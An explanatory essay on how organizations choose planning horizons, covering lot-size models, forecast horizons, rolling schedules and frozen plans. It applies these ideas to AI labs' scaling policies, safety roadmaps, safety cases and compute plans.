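# How organizations choose planning horizons, and what this means for AI lab roadmaps

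## What a planning horizon is, and which plans AI labs make

A planning horizon is how far into the future a plan extends. A shop that orders stock for the coming month has a horizon of one month, and a water company choosing a reservoir site may have one of fifty years. Oracle's *Planning Horizons*, a page from the software company's manuals, takes its definition from APICS, a professional society for resource management. Oracle adds that the plan must extend at least as far as the time it takes to obtain everything the product needs, including time for engineering, buying parts and manufacturing. A factory with a shorter horizon discovers shortages too late to order what is missing.

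AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a more acute form of the same problem. Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind order data centers well before they can use them, and some publish safety goals with target dates, without knowing what their models will be able to do by then. People who disagree about how far ahead an organization in this position should plan are often talking about different things, because "horizon" can mean at least five lengths of time.

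### Five lengths of time

The planning horizon is only one of the five. The commitment period is how long a decision binds the organization before it can undo that decision at acceptable cost. Lead time is the delay between deciding on something and having it in place. The review interval is the time between scheduled revisions of a plan or an assessment. Finally there is the range of useful forecasts: how far ahead the organization can predict the things that matter to it well enough to act on the prediction. (Operations theorists also speak of a "forecast horizon", but they mean something else by it, the distance beyond which information about the future no longer changes the best decision now.)

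Suppose a firm that makes glass bottles is considering a new factory, which would take three years to build. The loan would run for ten years, and the factory would fetch little on resale, so the decision would bind the firm for about that long. The firm's strategic plan covers five years, its directors review the budget every quarter, and its sales department can predict demand fairly well for one year. The firm is also considering an extra night shift, for which it can hire people within a month on three-month contracts.

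| | New factory | Extra night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 5 years | 6 months |
| Commitment period | 10 years | 3 months |
| Lead time | 3 years | 1 month |
| Review interval | 3 months | 3 months |
| Range of useful sales forecasts | 1 year | 1 year |

For the night shift, the forecast extends further than anything else in the column, so the firm can decide with some confidence. For the factory, the forecast ends two years before the first bottle leaves the line, and the commitment continues for five years after the strategic plan ends. Most of these lengths apply to a particular decision rather than to the whole organization, so it makes little sense to ask what "the firm's horizon" is.

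Now suppose that sales become erratic and a director demands a shorter horizon. The firm could meet that demand in three ways, with quite different effects. It could cut its strategic plan from five years to one, but the factory would still take three years to build, and the plan would no longer cover its opening. It could review the project monthly instead of quarterly, which would give the directors thirty-six reviews before the factory opens instead of twelve, though few of them could change much after the concrete is poured. Or it could rent a finished factory, which would shorten both the lead time and the commitment period, probably at a higher price per bottle.

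Commitment also grows gradually. Oracle's manual describes this for production schedules, where changing the distant part of a plan causes little disruption but a change close to the delivery date can be expensive. If the bottle firm cancels in the second month, it loses an architect's fee, but by the thirtieth month it would lose most of the cost of a factory. The length of a commitment period therefore depends on what cancellation cost is considered acceptable, and two directors who disagree about that will disagree about how long the firm is committed.

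### Fixed plans, rolling forecasts and triggers

Organizations also differ in whether they move a plan's end date as time passes. A fixed plan keeps the same end date, so its horizon shrinks. If the bottle firm's budget runs through December, its planning horizon is twelve months at the start of January and three months at the start of October. If a manager wants to order a machine in October and it takes six months to arrive, the plan won't cover the month of its arrival.

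A rolling forecast removes this oddity. The organization updates it at regular intervals, and it always looks the same distance ahead, say eighteen months. A firm that revises its forecast every week, but always up to the same December, does not have a rolling forecast. Morlidge (2017), in *We Need a Rolling Forecast! Really?*, complains that people who recommend the practice often take it to mean forecasting more frequently. The constant distance matters to him because of lead time. The captain of an oil tanker that needs a mile to change course has to see a mile ahead, while someone in a speedboat can manage by eye. An organization that commits too late cannot respond in time, though committing too early also takes away its freedom to respond.

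The bottle firm is worse off than the captain because it needs three years to change course and can see only one year ahead. Its directors can use Morlidge's principle to work out how far ahead they need to see, but that won't make their forecasts any good at that distance. The only other remedy is to change course faster.

Morlidge's test is to revise a forecast only when the information matters to a decision and has probably changed enough since last time to alter that decision. This test makes a single review interval for everything hard to defend. The bottle firm might review orders every week to set its shifts, and the long-run demand for glass once a year.

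Planners can roll their decisions forward as well as their forecasts. *An Analytic Framework for Evaluating Rolling Schedules* (Baker and Peterson) describes a procedure in which the planner works out the best decisions for several periods, carries out only those for the first, then updates the figures one period later and solves the problem again. Decisions for later periods stay provisional, so a plan can cover two years but commit the firm to only one month of decisions. *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making* (Sethi and Sorger, 1991) explains why planners don't look ahead indefinitely: forecasts of more distant periods are more expensive or less reliable, and often both. Beyond some point, nobody may be able to put probabilities on the outcomes.

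Rolling decisions work very well for the night shift. They help less with the factory, because the first period's decision commits the firm for ten years.

A plan can also include a trigger, which is an observed event or measurement, not a date, that requires the plan to change. The bottle firm might decide to order the factory when annual sales reach a certain level. Suppose its existing plant can make 100 million bottles a year and sales never grow by more than 10 percent a year. To have the new factory open before sales hit that limit, the firm must order it three years ahead, when sales reach 100/1.1³, or about 75 million. If sales could grow by 20 percent a year, the trigger must be about 58 million. Because the firm reviews sales quarterly, they could pass the trigger the day after one meeting and go unnoticed until the next, so at 10 percent growth the trigger should be about 73 million.

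A firm that uses a trigger doesn't have to predict which year it will need the factory, but it still has to forecast the fastest that sales could grow over the lead time. If it sets the trigger too low, it pays for a factory it may never fill, and if it sets the trigger too high, it has to turn customers away.

The AI version of this device is the if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a foreign-policy think tank, describes the general form. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the attraction is political. Someone who expects the ability next year can support the commitment because it will bring protections soon, and someone who expects it never to arrive can support it because it will require little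 beyond testing. But the primer also recommends that a lab estimate when the ability will arrive and staff its teams to have the protections ready by then, so the lab still has to plan around a date. That advice is sound because protections take time to build, and a lab that waits for the trigger before starting work on them can only stop or go on without them.

### Four kinds of plan at AI labs

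A scaling policy is a lab's published set of rules linking its models' capabilities to the tests it runs, the safeguards it adopts and its decisions about training and release. It is also called a frontier safety framework or a frontier AI safety policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, which trigger action when a model reaches them.

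Unlike a scaling policy, which covers the whole organization, a safety case covers one system. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. They expect developers to prepare one before a major decision such as a release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have focused too much on release, whereas in established safety engineering a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until it is retired.

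A safety roadmap is a lab's list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for instance, has a target of July 1, 2027 for a broad set of security improvements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such goals as public aims that the company will grade itself against, rather than hard commitments.

A compute plan is a lab's schedule for buying, leasing or building chips, data centers and power. "Compute" means computing power. Of the four plans, this one is most like the bottle factory, because the equipment takes time to arrive and the contracts still bind the lab after it arrives.

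### Capability and its pace

A capability is something an AI model can do or help a person do, such as writing working software. In scaling policies, the word usually refers to something dangerous. METR found that the three most common concerns were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

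The Carnegie primer warns that a model that seems to lack an ability in testing may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. So capabilities can arrive with a new model or through better use of an existing one, even after its release.

Labs therefore also track effective compute, which is easier to quantify. It is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines growth in effective compute as the growth in training compute that a developer would have needed to match a given performance with unchanged algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's policy, if a lab uses three times as much compute in one year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such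 years into one, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

A lab's effective compute figure depends on which measure of performance it picks. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists the simplifications involved in using a single number. A new technique might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and a factor of ten for a very large one. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they produce new ones. According to *GATE*, major labs still use effective compute in their strategic planning. It is probably a reasonable measure of overall pace, but a lab that knew its effective compute for the next three years exactly would still have to guess which abilities would come with it, and when.

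All four plans contain such a guess. Under a scaling policy, a model that improves quickly can pass a threshold between tests. A safety case may rest on the claim that a system is too weak to do serious harm, and that claim becomes less reliable as users learn to get more out of the system. If a dangerous ability arrives in March, a safeguard due in July will be too late, even if the team finishes it on schedule. In the compute plan, the pace of capabilities affects how much computing power the lab will want and how much customers will pay for what its models do. If progress is slow, the lab may pay for chips it cannot use and for safeguards against abilities its models do not have.

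When the future becomes harder to predict, an organization has to decide which of the five lengths to change, and whether to make them shorter or longer. The usual advice is to plan less far ahead, but for the bottle firm that was ambiguous, and on one reading useless. A lab that cannot foresee what its models will be like in a year might reasonably drop the later part of its plan as guesswork. It could also reasonably extend the plan, because a safeguard that takes two years to build needs an early start if the danger could come sooner than anyone expects. More frequent reviews take up staff time, and flexible contracts tend to cost more than rigid ones.

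## Theory: how far ahead a plan must look to get the next decision right

Operations theorists ask how much of the future a planner has to know to make the next decision correctly. For some decisions the answer is very little, so the bottle firm may not need better long-range forecasts, even though it can see only one year ahead and needs three years to build a factory.

### Only the first step has to be right

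A planner who makes a new plan every month carries out only the first month of each plan, so an error in the forecast for next year does harm only if it leads to a wrong decision this month. Two managers with very different forecasts for next year can still place the same order today.

Langholm (1962), in *A Restatement of the Problem of the Sufficient Economic Horizon*, traces the idea to the Swedish economist Ingvar Svennilson. In 1938 Svennilson defined the relevant horizon as the first break in the links between present and future beyond which a planner can ignore the future and still find the best current decision. Modigliani and Hohn (1955), in *Production Planning Over Time*, found such breaks in factory schedules. In their model, a factory's required deliveries in each period are known, and the goal is to meet them at the lowest cost. Under certain conditions, especially when storage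 is expensive relative to the marginal cost of production, the best plan divides into intervals, and the schedule for each interval depends essentially only on the deliveries due within it. Modigliani and Cohen later generalized this into a test of whether information about the future matters today. It is irrelevant if the best first move is the same whatever the information turns out to be.

Breaks occur because only stock connects one period to the next in these models. When the warehouse is empty, what the factory did earlier no longer affects what it should do later. *Further Results on Planning Horizons in the Production Smoothing Problem* found that horizons depend on such "bottlenecks", and that a full warehouse can also be one.

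### How many bottles to order

The best-known example comes from *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model* (Wagner and Whitin, 1958). Suppose a brewery buys pallets of bottles from a glass firm. Placing an order costs 100, whatever its size, and storing one pallet from one month to the next costs 1. The price per pallet never changes, so we can ignore it. The brewery needs 40, 60, 30 and 80 pallets over the next four months and must never run short. How many should it order now?

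The brewery has to balance order charges, which rise with the number of orders, against storage costs, which rise with their size. Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, recalls that the problem became manageable with the observation that there is always a cheapest plan in which no stock is left when a new order arrives. In such a plan each order covers a whole number of months, so the brewery only has to choose which months to order in. The table gives the lowest total cost for plans of one to four months, by the month of the last order.

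| Last order placed in | 1-month plan | 2-month plan | 3-month plan | 4-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 160 | 220 | 460 |
| Month 2 | | 200 | 230 | 390 |
| Month 3 | | | 260 | 340 |
| Month 4 | | | | 320 |
| **Cheapest** | **100** | **160** | **220** | **320** |

If the brewery places a single order in month one of the three-month plan, it pays 100 for the order, 60 to store the second month's pallets for one month, and 2 × 30 = 60 to store the third month's pallets for two months, a total of 220. If it places its last order in month two, it pays 100 for each of two orders and 30 to store the third month's pallets for one month, a total of 230. If it places its last order in month three, it pays 160 for the best two-month plan and 100 for the last order, a total of 260.

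As the plan grows from one month to three, the best first order rises from 40 to 100 to 130. The cheapest four-month plan places a new order in month four, so the first order stays at 130.

The brewery can now stop looking ahead, because the first order should be 130 whatever demand is in month five or later. Even if month five is very busy, the brewery would not save money by making an earlier order cover months four and five together. Stretching an earlier order over month four alone already costs more than placing a new one, and storing extra pallets for month five would add to the bill. In Wagner's example of a 50-period problem, if the best plan for the first five periods places an order in period five, then the best decisions for periods one to four do not depend on demand in periods six to fifty.

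The brewery doesn't need an accurate forecast for month four either. If demand that month is d, the plan with its last order in month three costs 260 + d, and the plan with its last order in month four costs 320. The second plan costs no more than the first whenever d is 60 or more, and the other two plans cost more than either. A sales manager's estimate of "at least 60" is therefore enough, and knowing whether the true figure was 80 or 500 wouldn't improve today's decision.

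If month four's demand is only 50, the four-month plan's last order moves to month three and its first order falls to 100, for a total cost of 310. The best first order now also depends on month five. Assuming the brewery needs nothing after that month, if month five's demand is 20, the best first order is 130 and the total cost is 340. If it is 100, the best first order is 100 and the total cost is 410. A fairly small change in a number the brewery already knew means it has to look further ahead.

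### Forecast horizon and decision horizon

In the original example, the brewery's forecast horizon is four months, because learning about demand after that would not change the best order now. Its decision horizon, the part of the plan it can safely fix, is three months. The forecast horizon is usually longer, as it is here, where the brewery had to look at month four to settle the first three.

*Optimal Backlogging Over an Infinite Horizon*, by Ghate and Smith, defines exactly how far ahead a firm that will operate indefinitely must forecast to get its first decision right. The definition applies to a class of problems, meaning all the sequences of demands and costs that the planner considers possible. A horizon of N periods is a forecast horizon for that class if, for every sequence in it, the planner can use the first N periods of data to find a first decision that remains best under every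 continuation the class allows. The minimum forecast horizon is the smallest such N. For any shorter horizon, the class contains two sequences that are identical up to that point but have no best first decision in common.

A forecast horizon depends on what the planner considers possible. Bes and Sethi (1988) made this explicit in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* by treating horizons as conditional. The brewery has a four-month forecast horizon if it can rule out demand below 60 in month four, and may have to look further if it cannot.

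Ghate and Smith also derive a formula for the minimum forecast horizon of a factory that can store its product or deliver late. Suppose first that there is no interest, that a unit costs at least 10 to make today and will never cost more than 12 to make later, and that storage costs at least 0.01 a day. Making a unit early can save at most 2, which is what 200 days of storage would cost. Demand more than 200 days away therefore can't affect what the factory should make today. With interest at 10 percent a year, the formula gives 154 days. If the later cost could be as high as 20, it gives 711.

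The planner can calculate this before collecting any demand data, since the formula uses only bounds on costs and an interest rate. But it assumes that the factory can always make one more unit at no more than the maximum cost, which excludes factories that run at full capacity. Ghate and Smith call this their most restrictive assumption.

### The cost of stopping too soon

Often the planner cannot look as far ahead as the forecast horizon, or there isn't one. For the lot-size problem, *Rolling Planning Horizons* (1986) shows that the extra cost of planning for only T periods is at most the value of perfect information about everything after T.

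In the earlier case where month four's demand is 50, month five's demand could be either 20 or 100, with none after that. A brewery that ignores month five will order 100 now. If month five's demand is 100, that order is right. If it is 20, the brewery will pay 350 when it could have paid 340. Ignoring month five can therefore cost it at most 10, so it should not pay a forecaster 15 to predict that month's demand.

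The distant future is nearly always uncertain, so a useful way to judge a planning horizon is to ask how much loss that uncertainty causes. Alden and Smith (1992), in *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes*, derived a bound on the loss for a much broader class of problems. Sethi and Sorger explain that when the planner discounts future costs, the loss shrinks geometrically as the horizon lengthens. If each extra period cut the loss by 10 percent, the first ten extra periods would remove 65 percent of the original loss and the next ten only another 23 percent. Simulations can address the separate question of how well rolling schedules do in practice.

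### When forecasts cost money

Most of this work treats information about the future as free. Sethi and Sorger instead model a planner who can pay to learn future demand exactly, one period at a time. After each purchase, the planner compares the expected cost of buying another period's demand with the expected cost of stopping and deciding on production immediately. The planner therefore chooses the planning horizon afresh each time, based on the demand revealed so far.

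In their numerical example, a factory can make 0, 1 or 3.5 units per period. First-period demand has a 60 percent chance of being 3 and a 40 percent chance of being 1. The oracle charges 0.01 to reveal the current period's demand, 0.02 for the next period's and 0.03 for the one after. The planner should always buy the first answer. If first-period demand is 3, the factory should make 3.5 units, and no more information is worth its price. If it is 1, the planner should ask about the second period. If second-period demand is 0, the factory should make 1 unit. If it is 2, the planner should also ask about the third period, and the factory should make nothing if third-period demand is 1, or 1 unit if it is 3.

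Under this policy, the planner looks at one period 60 percent of the time, two periods 8 percent and three periods 32 percent. At one point later in the example, the planner should buy nothing from the oracle, because the factory should run at its maximum whatever the answer would have been. Demand has just been 4, the highest possible, and will probably stay high.

According to this theory, a company that always forecasts eighteen months ahead will sometimes buy information it cannot use and at other times stop forecasting too early. The theory is hard to apply literally because, to judge whether the next answer is worth 0.03, the planner must already know the probability of each possible answer and what the factory should do in each case. Sethi and Sorger's example has only five periods and five levels of demand, yet the number of cases grows so quickly after the first period that they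 follow just one path. The theory allows for an unreliable oracle, but the planner has to know how unreliable it is.

### When decisions can be adjusted

In *Prediction*, Millner and Heyen (2018) model whether a planner gains more from accurate short-range forecasts or accurate long-range ones. Their model can be used to test the common assumption that long-range forecasts must be valuable if the distant future is very uncertain.

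Imagine that the bottle firm chooses the number of workers on its night shift, X, every month. There is an ideal number, θ, which changes over time and which the firm does not know in advance. The firm bears two costs each month:

- ½(X − θ)² for having the wrong number of workers
- ½α × (change in X)² for hiring or dismissing people, where α measures how costly adjustment is

The second cost rises with the square of the change, so sudden moves are expensive. Hiring ten workers at once costs 50α, while hiring one a month for ten months costs 5α. Early warning therefore saves money, which ought to favor long-range forecasts.

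Every month the firm receives new forecasts of the ideal number for all future months. The accuracy of a forecast depends only on how many months ahead it is made. Millner and Heyen measure accuracy by precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. For a month that is initially four months away, the firm receives forecasts four, three, two and one months ahead. Its final estimate combines these forecasts with its initial belief, and the precision of that estimate is the sum of their precisions.

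The firm's best policy is to set its new number of workers to a weighted average of the current number and the expected ideals for this month and each later month, with the weights on the ideals falling by a constant ratio. If adjustment is free, all the weight goes on this month's ideal. If it is prohibitively expensive, the firm should keep the current number. Millner and Heyen consider an adjustment cost of α = 3 fairly large, since the firm would then adjust to less than 10 percent of the variability in the ideal. With α = 3 and a discount factor of 0.95 per month, their formula puts 58 percent of the weight on the current number of workers, 19 percent on this month's ideal, 11 percent on next month's and 6 percent on the month after that. All the months ten or more away get about 0.1 percent combined.

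Millner and Heyen first calculate how much a small improvement in the forecast would be worth at each distance, assuming the improvements don't affect one another. Discounting makes a distant forecast less valuable, but two other effects can easily outweigh it. The firm knows less about distant months to begin with, and an early warning improves every decision between now and then. With the same α and discount factor, suppose the squared precision of the firm's initial beliefs falls by 10 percent with each extra month. A small improvement in the ten-month forecast is then worth about 2.4 times as much as the same improvement in the one-month forecast.

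The ranking changes once the forecasts interact. Millner and Heyen give the planner a budget of precision to divide among forecast distances, and compute the best division numerically. Most of the budget goes to forecasts one to four steps ahead, even when the distant future is much more uncertain than the near future. As α rises, the planner shifts some precision to longer distances, but forecasts more than ten steps ahead get very little even when adjustment costs are very high. Short-range forecasts get the most because every distant month eventually becomes a near one, so a good one-month forecast will correct the errors of earlier forecasts as well as help with the month at hand.

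Under the imaginary budget, precision is equally hard to get at every distance. In reality, it is probably harder to get for remote months, which would strengthen the case for the short range. But that range is counted in steps, and a step is the time between forecast updates, which could be a day for the weather or a quarter for inflation. If a firm gets one serious forecast a year, four steps are four years.

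The model also leaves out lead time. It covers costly adjustment but not delayed adjustment, so it suits the night shift better than the factory. The American Economic Association makes a similar distinction in its summary of the work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021). Farmers must choose a crop at the start of the season and can't switch if the weather is bad, so they need a forecast that covers the whole season.

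### When decisions cannot be undone

An irreversible decision differs from an expensive adjustment because the firm cannot pay to undo it. The firm in Millner and Heyen's model can always return to its old number of workers by paying the same adjustment cost again, but a firm that builds a factory with no resale value cannot recover the money it spent.

Suppose the factory costs 100. In a year the firm will learn whether the factory is worth 160 or 60, and the two are equally likely. Its expected value is 110, so building now has an expected profit of 10. If the firm waits a year and builds only in the good case, it has a one-half chance of making 60, an expected profit of 30. It should wait unless the delay would cost it more than 20.

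Suppose the firm could resell the factory for the full 100. It could build at once and sell in the bad case, and its expected profit would be 30, the same as if it waited. If the resale price were 80, the firm would make 60 in the good case and lose 20 in the bad one, so building now would have an expected profit of 20. Waiting would then be worth only 10 more than building. The value of waiting depends on how much of its money the firm could recover.

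Economists have studied this kind of problem at least since Arrow and Fisher's 1974 work, which Millner and Heyen cite as an example of a model with two periods and learning in between. The problem fits the theory of forecast horizons quite well. What happens to the factory in a year matters today because it could change the first step. Waiting is often an attractive first step because it leaves more options open than building does. But it helps only if the firm will learn something before it has to decide. If nobody will know more about the demand for glass next year than they know today, the firm gives up a year of production for nothing. With a three-year lead time, a firm that waits one year will have no new factory for four years.

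### When the possible futures are unknown

All these results assume that the planner knows what could happen and what it would cost. *Forecast, solution, and rolling horizons in operations management problems* (Chand, Hsu and Sethi, 2002) classified more than 200 papers on the subject, most of them about inventory, production, capacity expansion, machine replacement and warehousing. The assumption is reasonable in those fields because a planner, at a brewery for example, usually knows the costs and can estimate the range of demand.

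The brewery's first order stays the same whatever demand is after month four, but it can change if the cost of ordering in month four changes. If that month's order charge were 130 instead of 100, the plan with a new order in month four would cost 350 in total, and the plan with its last order in month three would cost 340. Switching to the cheaper plan would reduce the first order from 130 to 100. Wagner warns that seemingly minor changes in assumptions, such as a limit on production capacity or on total inventory, can make the problem much more complex.

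The results also differ in how much a planner must know about the future. Sethi and Sorger's method of buying forecasts needs probabilities. Without them, they fall back on forecast horizons, which require only a set of possible futures. A planner who cannot say how likely a demand of 60 is may still be able to rule out lower demand.

Langholm offers a weaker test for planners who can't describe the later future at all. The planner varies the condition the firm could be in when the plan ends, such as how much stock or how many machines it has, and checks whether the best decision today changes. In one of his models, which weights storage and production costs equally, raising the final stock by 100 units changes today's rate of production by 85 units if the plan ends one period from now, and by about 1 unit if it ends five periods from now. The influence never vanishes, but a factory that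 can only adjust production in steps of ten could ignore a change of 1 unit.

Planners can also deal with the unknown future beyond a plan by estimating how valuable their position will be when the plan ends. *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite* (Woodford, 2018) models people as deciding the way chess and go programs do, by looking a limited distance ahead and then using experience to judge the resulting position. Valuing the final position makes a short plan much more sensible. A firm that instead treats its leftover machines as worthless at the end of year five will stop maintaining them in year four. But experience is a guide only if the new positions resemble earlier ones. A lab whose models are about to gain abilities that no model has had before has little experience to help it value its position in three years.

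Two other assumptions fit AI labs badly. The lot-size result depends on stock running out, which separates one part of the plan from the next. A lab's trained models, accumulated research and data centers rarely run out, so its plan may not divide cleanly into parts. The firm in Millner and Heyen's model cannot influence what it forecasts, but a lab partly determines how fast its own models improve. Millner and Heyen caution that their conclusions apply less well to large entities whose actions strongly affect the uncertainties they face.

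The test of whether information would change the next step still applies, and it requires no probabilities or formula. If the safeguard takes two years to build and the dangerous ability will arrive in one to two years, the lab should start work today. Learning whether the ability will come in month 13 or month 20 would not change that. If the ability might instead be ten years away, the lab has a harder choice between starting now and working on something else first, and a better forecast could be very useful. In both cases, the lab needs a defensible estimate of the earliest plausible date more than a best guess.

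That estimate is also the weakest part of the method. Langholm admits that his test depends on the number and variety of final conditions the planner considers. A decision that looks right in all five listed futures may be badly wrong in an unlisted sixth, and extending the plan by a year will not help if the longer plan omits that future too. The bounds on the loss have the same weakness, since they cover only the costs that someone has included. Where an unlisted future could do serious damage, the planner has some reason to prefer a first step that is easy to reverse, even if another step looks slightly better in every listed future.

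## Rolling forecasts: simulations, an experiment and surveys

Theory puts an upper limit on how much a firm with a rolling plan can lose by looking only a few periods ahead. Researchers measure the actual loss by simulating a factory or a buyer over hundreds of periods, replanning every period, and comparing the total cost with the lowest cost possible with perfect foresight.

### What a short look-ahead costs

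Baker ran an early experiment with rolling schedules in 1977. The schedules came very close to the optimum when demand was known and changing the plan cost nothing, according to *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules* (Kazan, Nagi and Rump, 2000).

*A Note on Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* (Van den Heuvel and Wagelmans, 2002) simulates a buyer similar to the brewery. This buyer needs an average of 100 units per period for 300 periods, and pays 800 for each order and 1 to store a unit for one period. The buyer knows demand exactly for the periods in the plan. The table shows the percentage by which total cost exceeded the optimum. In the variable case, demand has a standard deviation of 22. In the last column, the buyer also plans for later periods, assuming average demand of 100 in each.

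| Periods known | Constant demand | Variable demand | Variable demand, later periods assumed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 19 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first four periods, and a five-period plan does worse than a four-period one. With constant demand, the buyer should order every four periods, which costs 800 for the order and 600 for storage, or 350 per period. But a buyer with a five-period plan acts as if business will end after period five, so the cheapest choice seems to be one order for all five periods, at 360 per period. The buyer repeats this mistake every time. With a six-period plan, the cheapest choice is two orders of three periods each, at 367 per period. The loss at 19 periods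 occurs because two plans tie and the program always picks the one with the shorter first order.

The last column shows that a rough estimate of later demand can help more than knowing demand exactly for another period or two. A buyer who knows demand for five periods and assumes average demand afterwards does better than one who knows it for six and assumes nothing about later periods. Urban and Russell (1993) found that extending a plan with forecasts was worthwhile even when the forecast errors were relatively large. *Improved Rolling Schedules for the Dynamic Single-Level Lot-Sizing Problem* (2000) reports a different correction, which counts only part of an order's cost if the order will also serve periods after the plan ends. With that change, the length of the plan made little difference to the results.

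The guess hurts the buyer who knows the demand for only three periods. This buyer will often order for a fourth period too, assuming it will need 100 units. If it needs 110, the buyer has to pay 800 for a new order to cover the last ten. So it is safer to use a guess about the future to choose a first step than to build the exact guessed quantity into that step.

A simple rule, Silver-Meal, does nearly as well as the full calculation. It adds another period's demand to an order for as long as this lowers the average cost per period. In the same variable case, its costs stayed about 1 percent above the optimum whenever the buyer knew at least five periods of demand. It did worse when demand was strongly seasonal, with costs almost 5 percent above the optimum in the most seasonal case.

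More variable demand does not always require a longer plan. With ten known periods, the loss was 4.7 percent for constant demand and 1.2 percent for variable demand. Federgruen and Tzur's *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (1994) likewise found that forecast horizons usually cover only a few orders, particularly when costs or demand vary a lot. A likely reason is that an unusually busy month justifies its own order, as month four did for the brewery.

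These simulations can isolate the effect of the plan's length because everything else stays the same. But the percentages apply to only one set of costs. The buyer is also generously assumed to know exactly what will happen in the next few periods, and can change later orders for free.

### Nervous schedules

A revised plan may suit the brewery but cause trouble for the firm that makes its bottles. In the earlier example, the brewery needs 40, 60, 30 and 50 pallets over four months, so it plans to order 100 now and 80 in month three. The bottle firm reserves time on its production line for both orders. A month later, the brewery learns that it will need 20 pallets in month five. It should now order 100 in month three, although none of the earlier figures has changed. Then its sales department raises the forecast for month four from 50 to 120, and the best plan becomes ordering 30 pallets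 in month three and 140 in month four. The brewery has now given the bottle firm three different figures for month three (80, 100 and 30).

Planners call this "nervousness", meaning that new information keeps changing orders that others have already begun to prepare for. Federgruen and Tzur distinguish two causes. The first change in the example came from the cut-off horizon, because month five was outside the original plan, and the second came from revised data.

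These changes can be expensive. Lin, Krajewski and colleagues explain in *The effects of environmental factors on the design of master production scheduling* (1994) that a larger order can force a factory to rush work or take parts meant for another product. A smaller one can leave it with idle workers and unused components.

Changes can also make a plan impossible to carry out, even when every forecast is correct. *Demand forecast accuracy and performance of inventory policies* (Dellaert and Jeunet, 2003) gives an example in which a planner knows exactly how many finished products customers will want over the next four periods. In period three, the planner first sees the demand for period six and schedules a larger batch of one component. But that batch takes a period to make, so the factory would have needed 249 units of another part in period two, and it had only 221.

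Kazan and colleagues simulated the two causes separately, in runs of 1,040 periods, with plans covering 4 to 16 periods. They charged the factory for changing its schedule, with higher charges for changes to periods closer to the present. For example, when an ordinary order cost 40, adding one for the current period cost an extra 20, while adding one for ten periods ahead cost an extra 2.

In the first set of runs, forecasts never changed once they entered the plan, so all the nervousness came from the cut-off horizon. Ordering and storage costs were close to the optimum even with a six-period plan. The cost of changes was higher with short plans but fell rapidly as plans got longer, and total cost approached the optimum.

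In the second set, every forecast in the plan could change each period. Longer plans still helped, but total cost leveled off far above the optimum. When an order cost 40, every method cost over 70 percent more than the optimum. Even without the cost of changes, the best method was still at least 20 percent above the optimum. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since the optimum assumes perfect foresight and no changes. Kazan and colleagues also chose the charges for changes, so the 70 percent is not an estimate for any real factory. Together, the two sets show that a longer plan can largely remove the nervousness caused by planning too short a period, but does much less about the nervousness caused by forecasts that keep changing.

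Costs also depended on which forecasts were revised most. They were highest when revisions were largest for the next period and smallest for distant ones, and lowest when the pattern was reversed. This fits Millner and Heyen's conclusion that a planner should spend most of a budget for accuracy on the near future. Dellaert and Jeunet found that whether there was any forecast error mattered more than how large it was, although reducing the error always helped.

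Both causes probably affect AI labs. A lab that plans one model at a time may discover that the next model needs a different kind of data center, a problem caused by the cut-off horizon. If the lab's estimate of what the current model can do changes every month, a longer plan won't keep the safety team from having to change direction repeatedly.

### Freezing the plan and replanning less often

One remedy is to freeze the first part of a schedule, so that the planner cannot change it when new information arrives. This frozen interval is a commitment period that the organization chooses for itself. It differs from a decision horizon because its decisions stay fixed even if later information could improve them.

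In *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (1987), Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu simulated different frozen intervals and planning horizons. They found that freezing the schedule for up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs.

That result came from a setting with known demand. When demand is uncertain, a factory that cannot change its schedule needs spare stock to cover forecast errors. Suppose the bottle firm's weekly errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 100 pallets. The total error then has a standard deviation of 200 pallets over four weeks and 400 over sixteen, so a longer freeze requires more spare stock. Forecasts for later weeks also tend to be worse, which would make the requirement grow faster. In 1990, Sridharan and Berry extended the simulations to uncertain demand and varied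 the frozen interval, the replanning interval and the length of the forecast. Lin and colleagues report that these simulations showed a trade-off between the amount of spare stock and the number of schedule changes.

People in the same company may disagree about this trade-off. Lin and colleagues point out that manufacturing would like a long freeze, so it can work steadily and keep prices low, while marketing would like a short one, so customers can change their orders.

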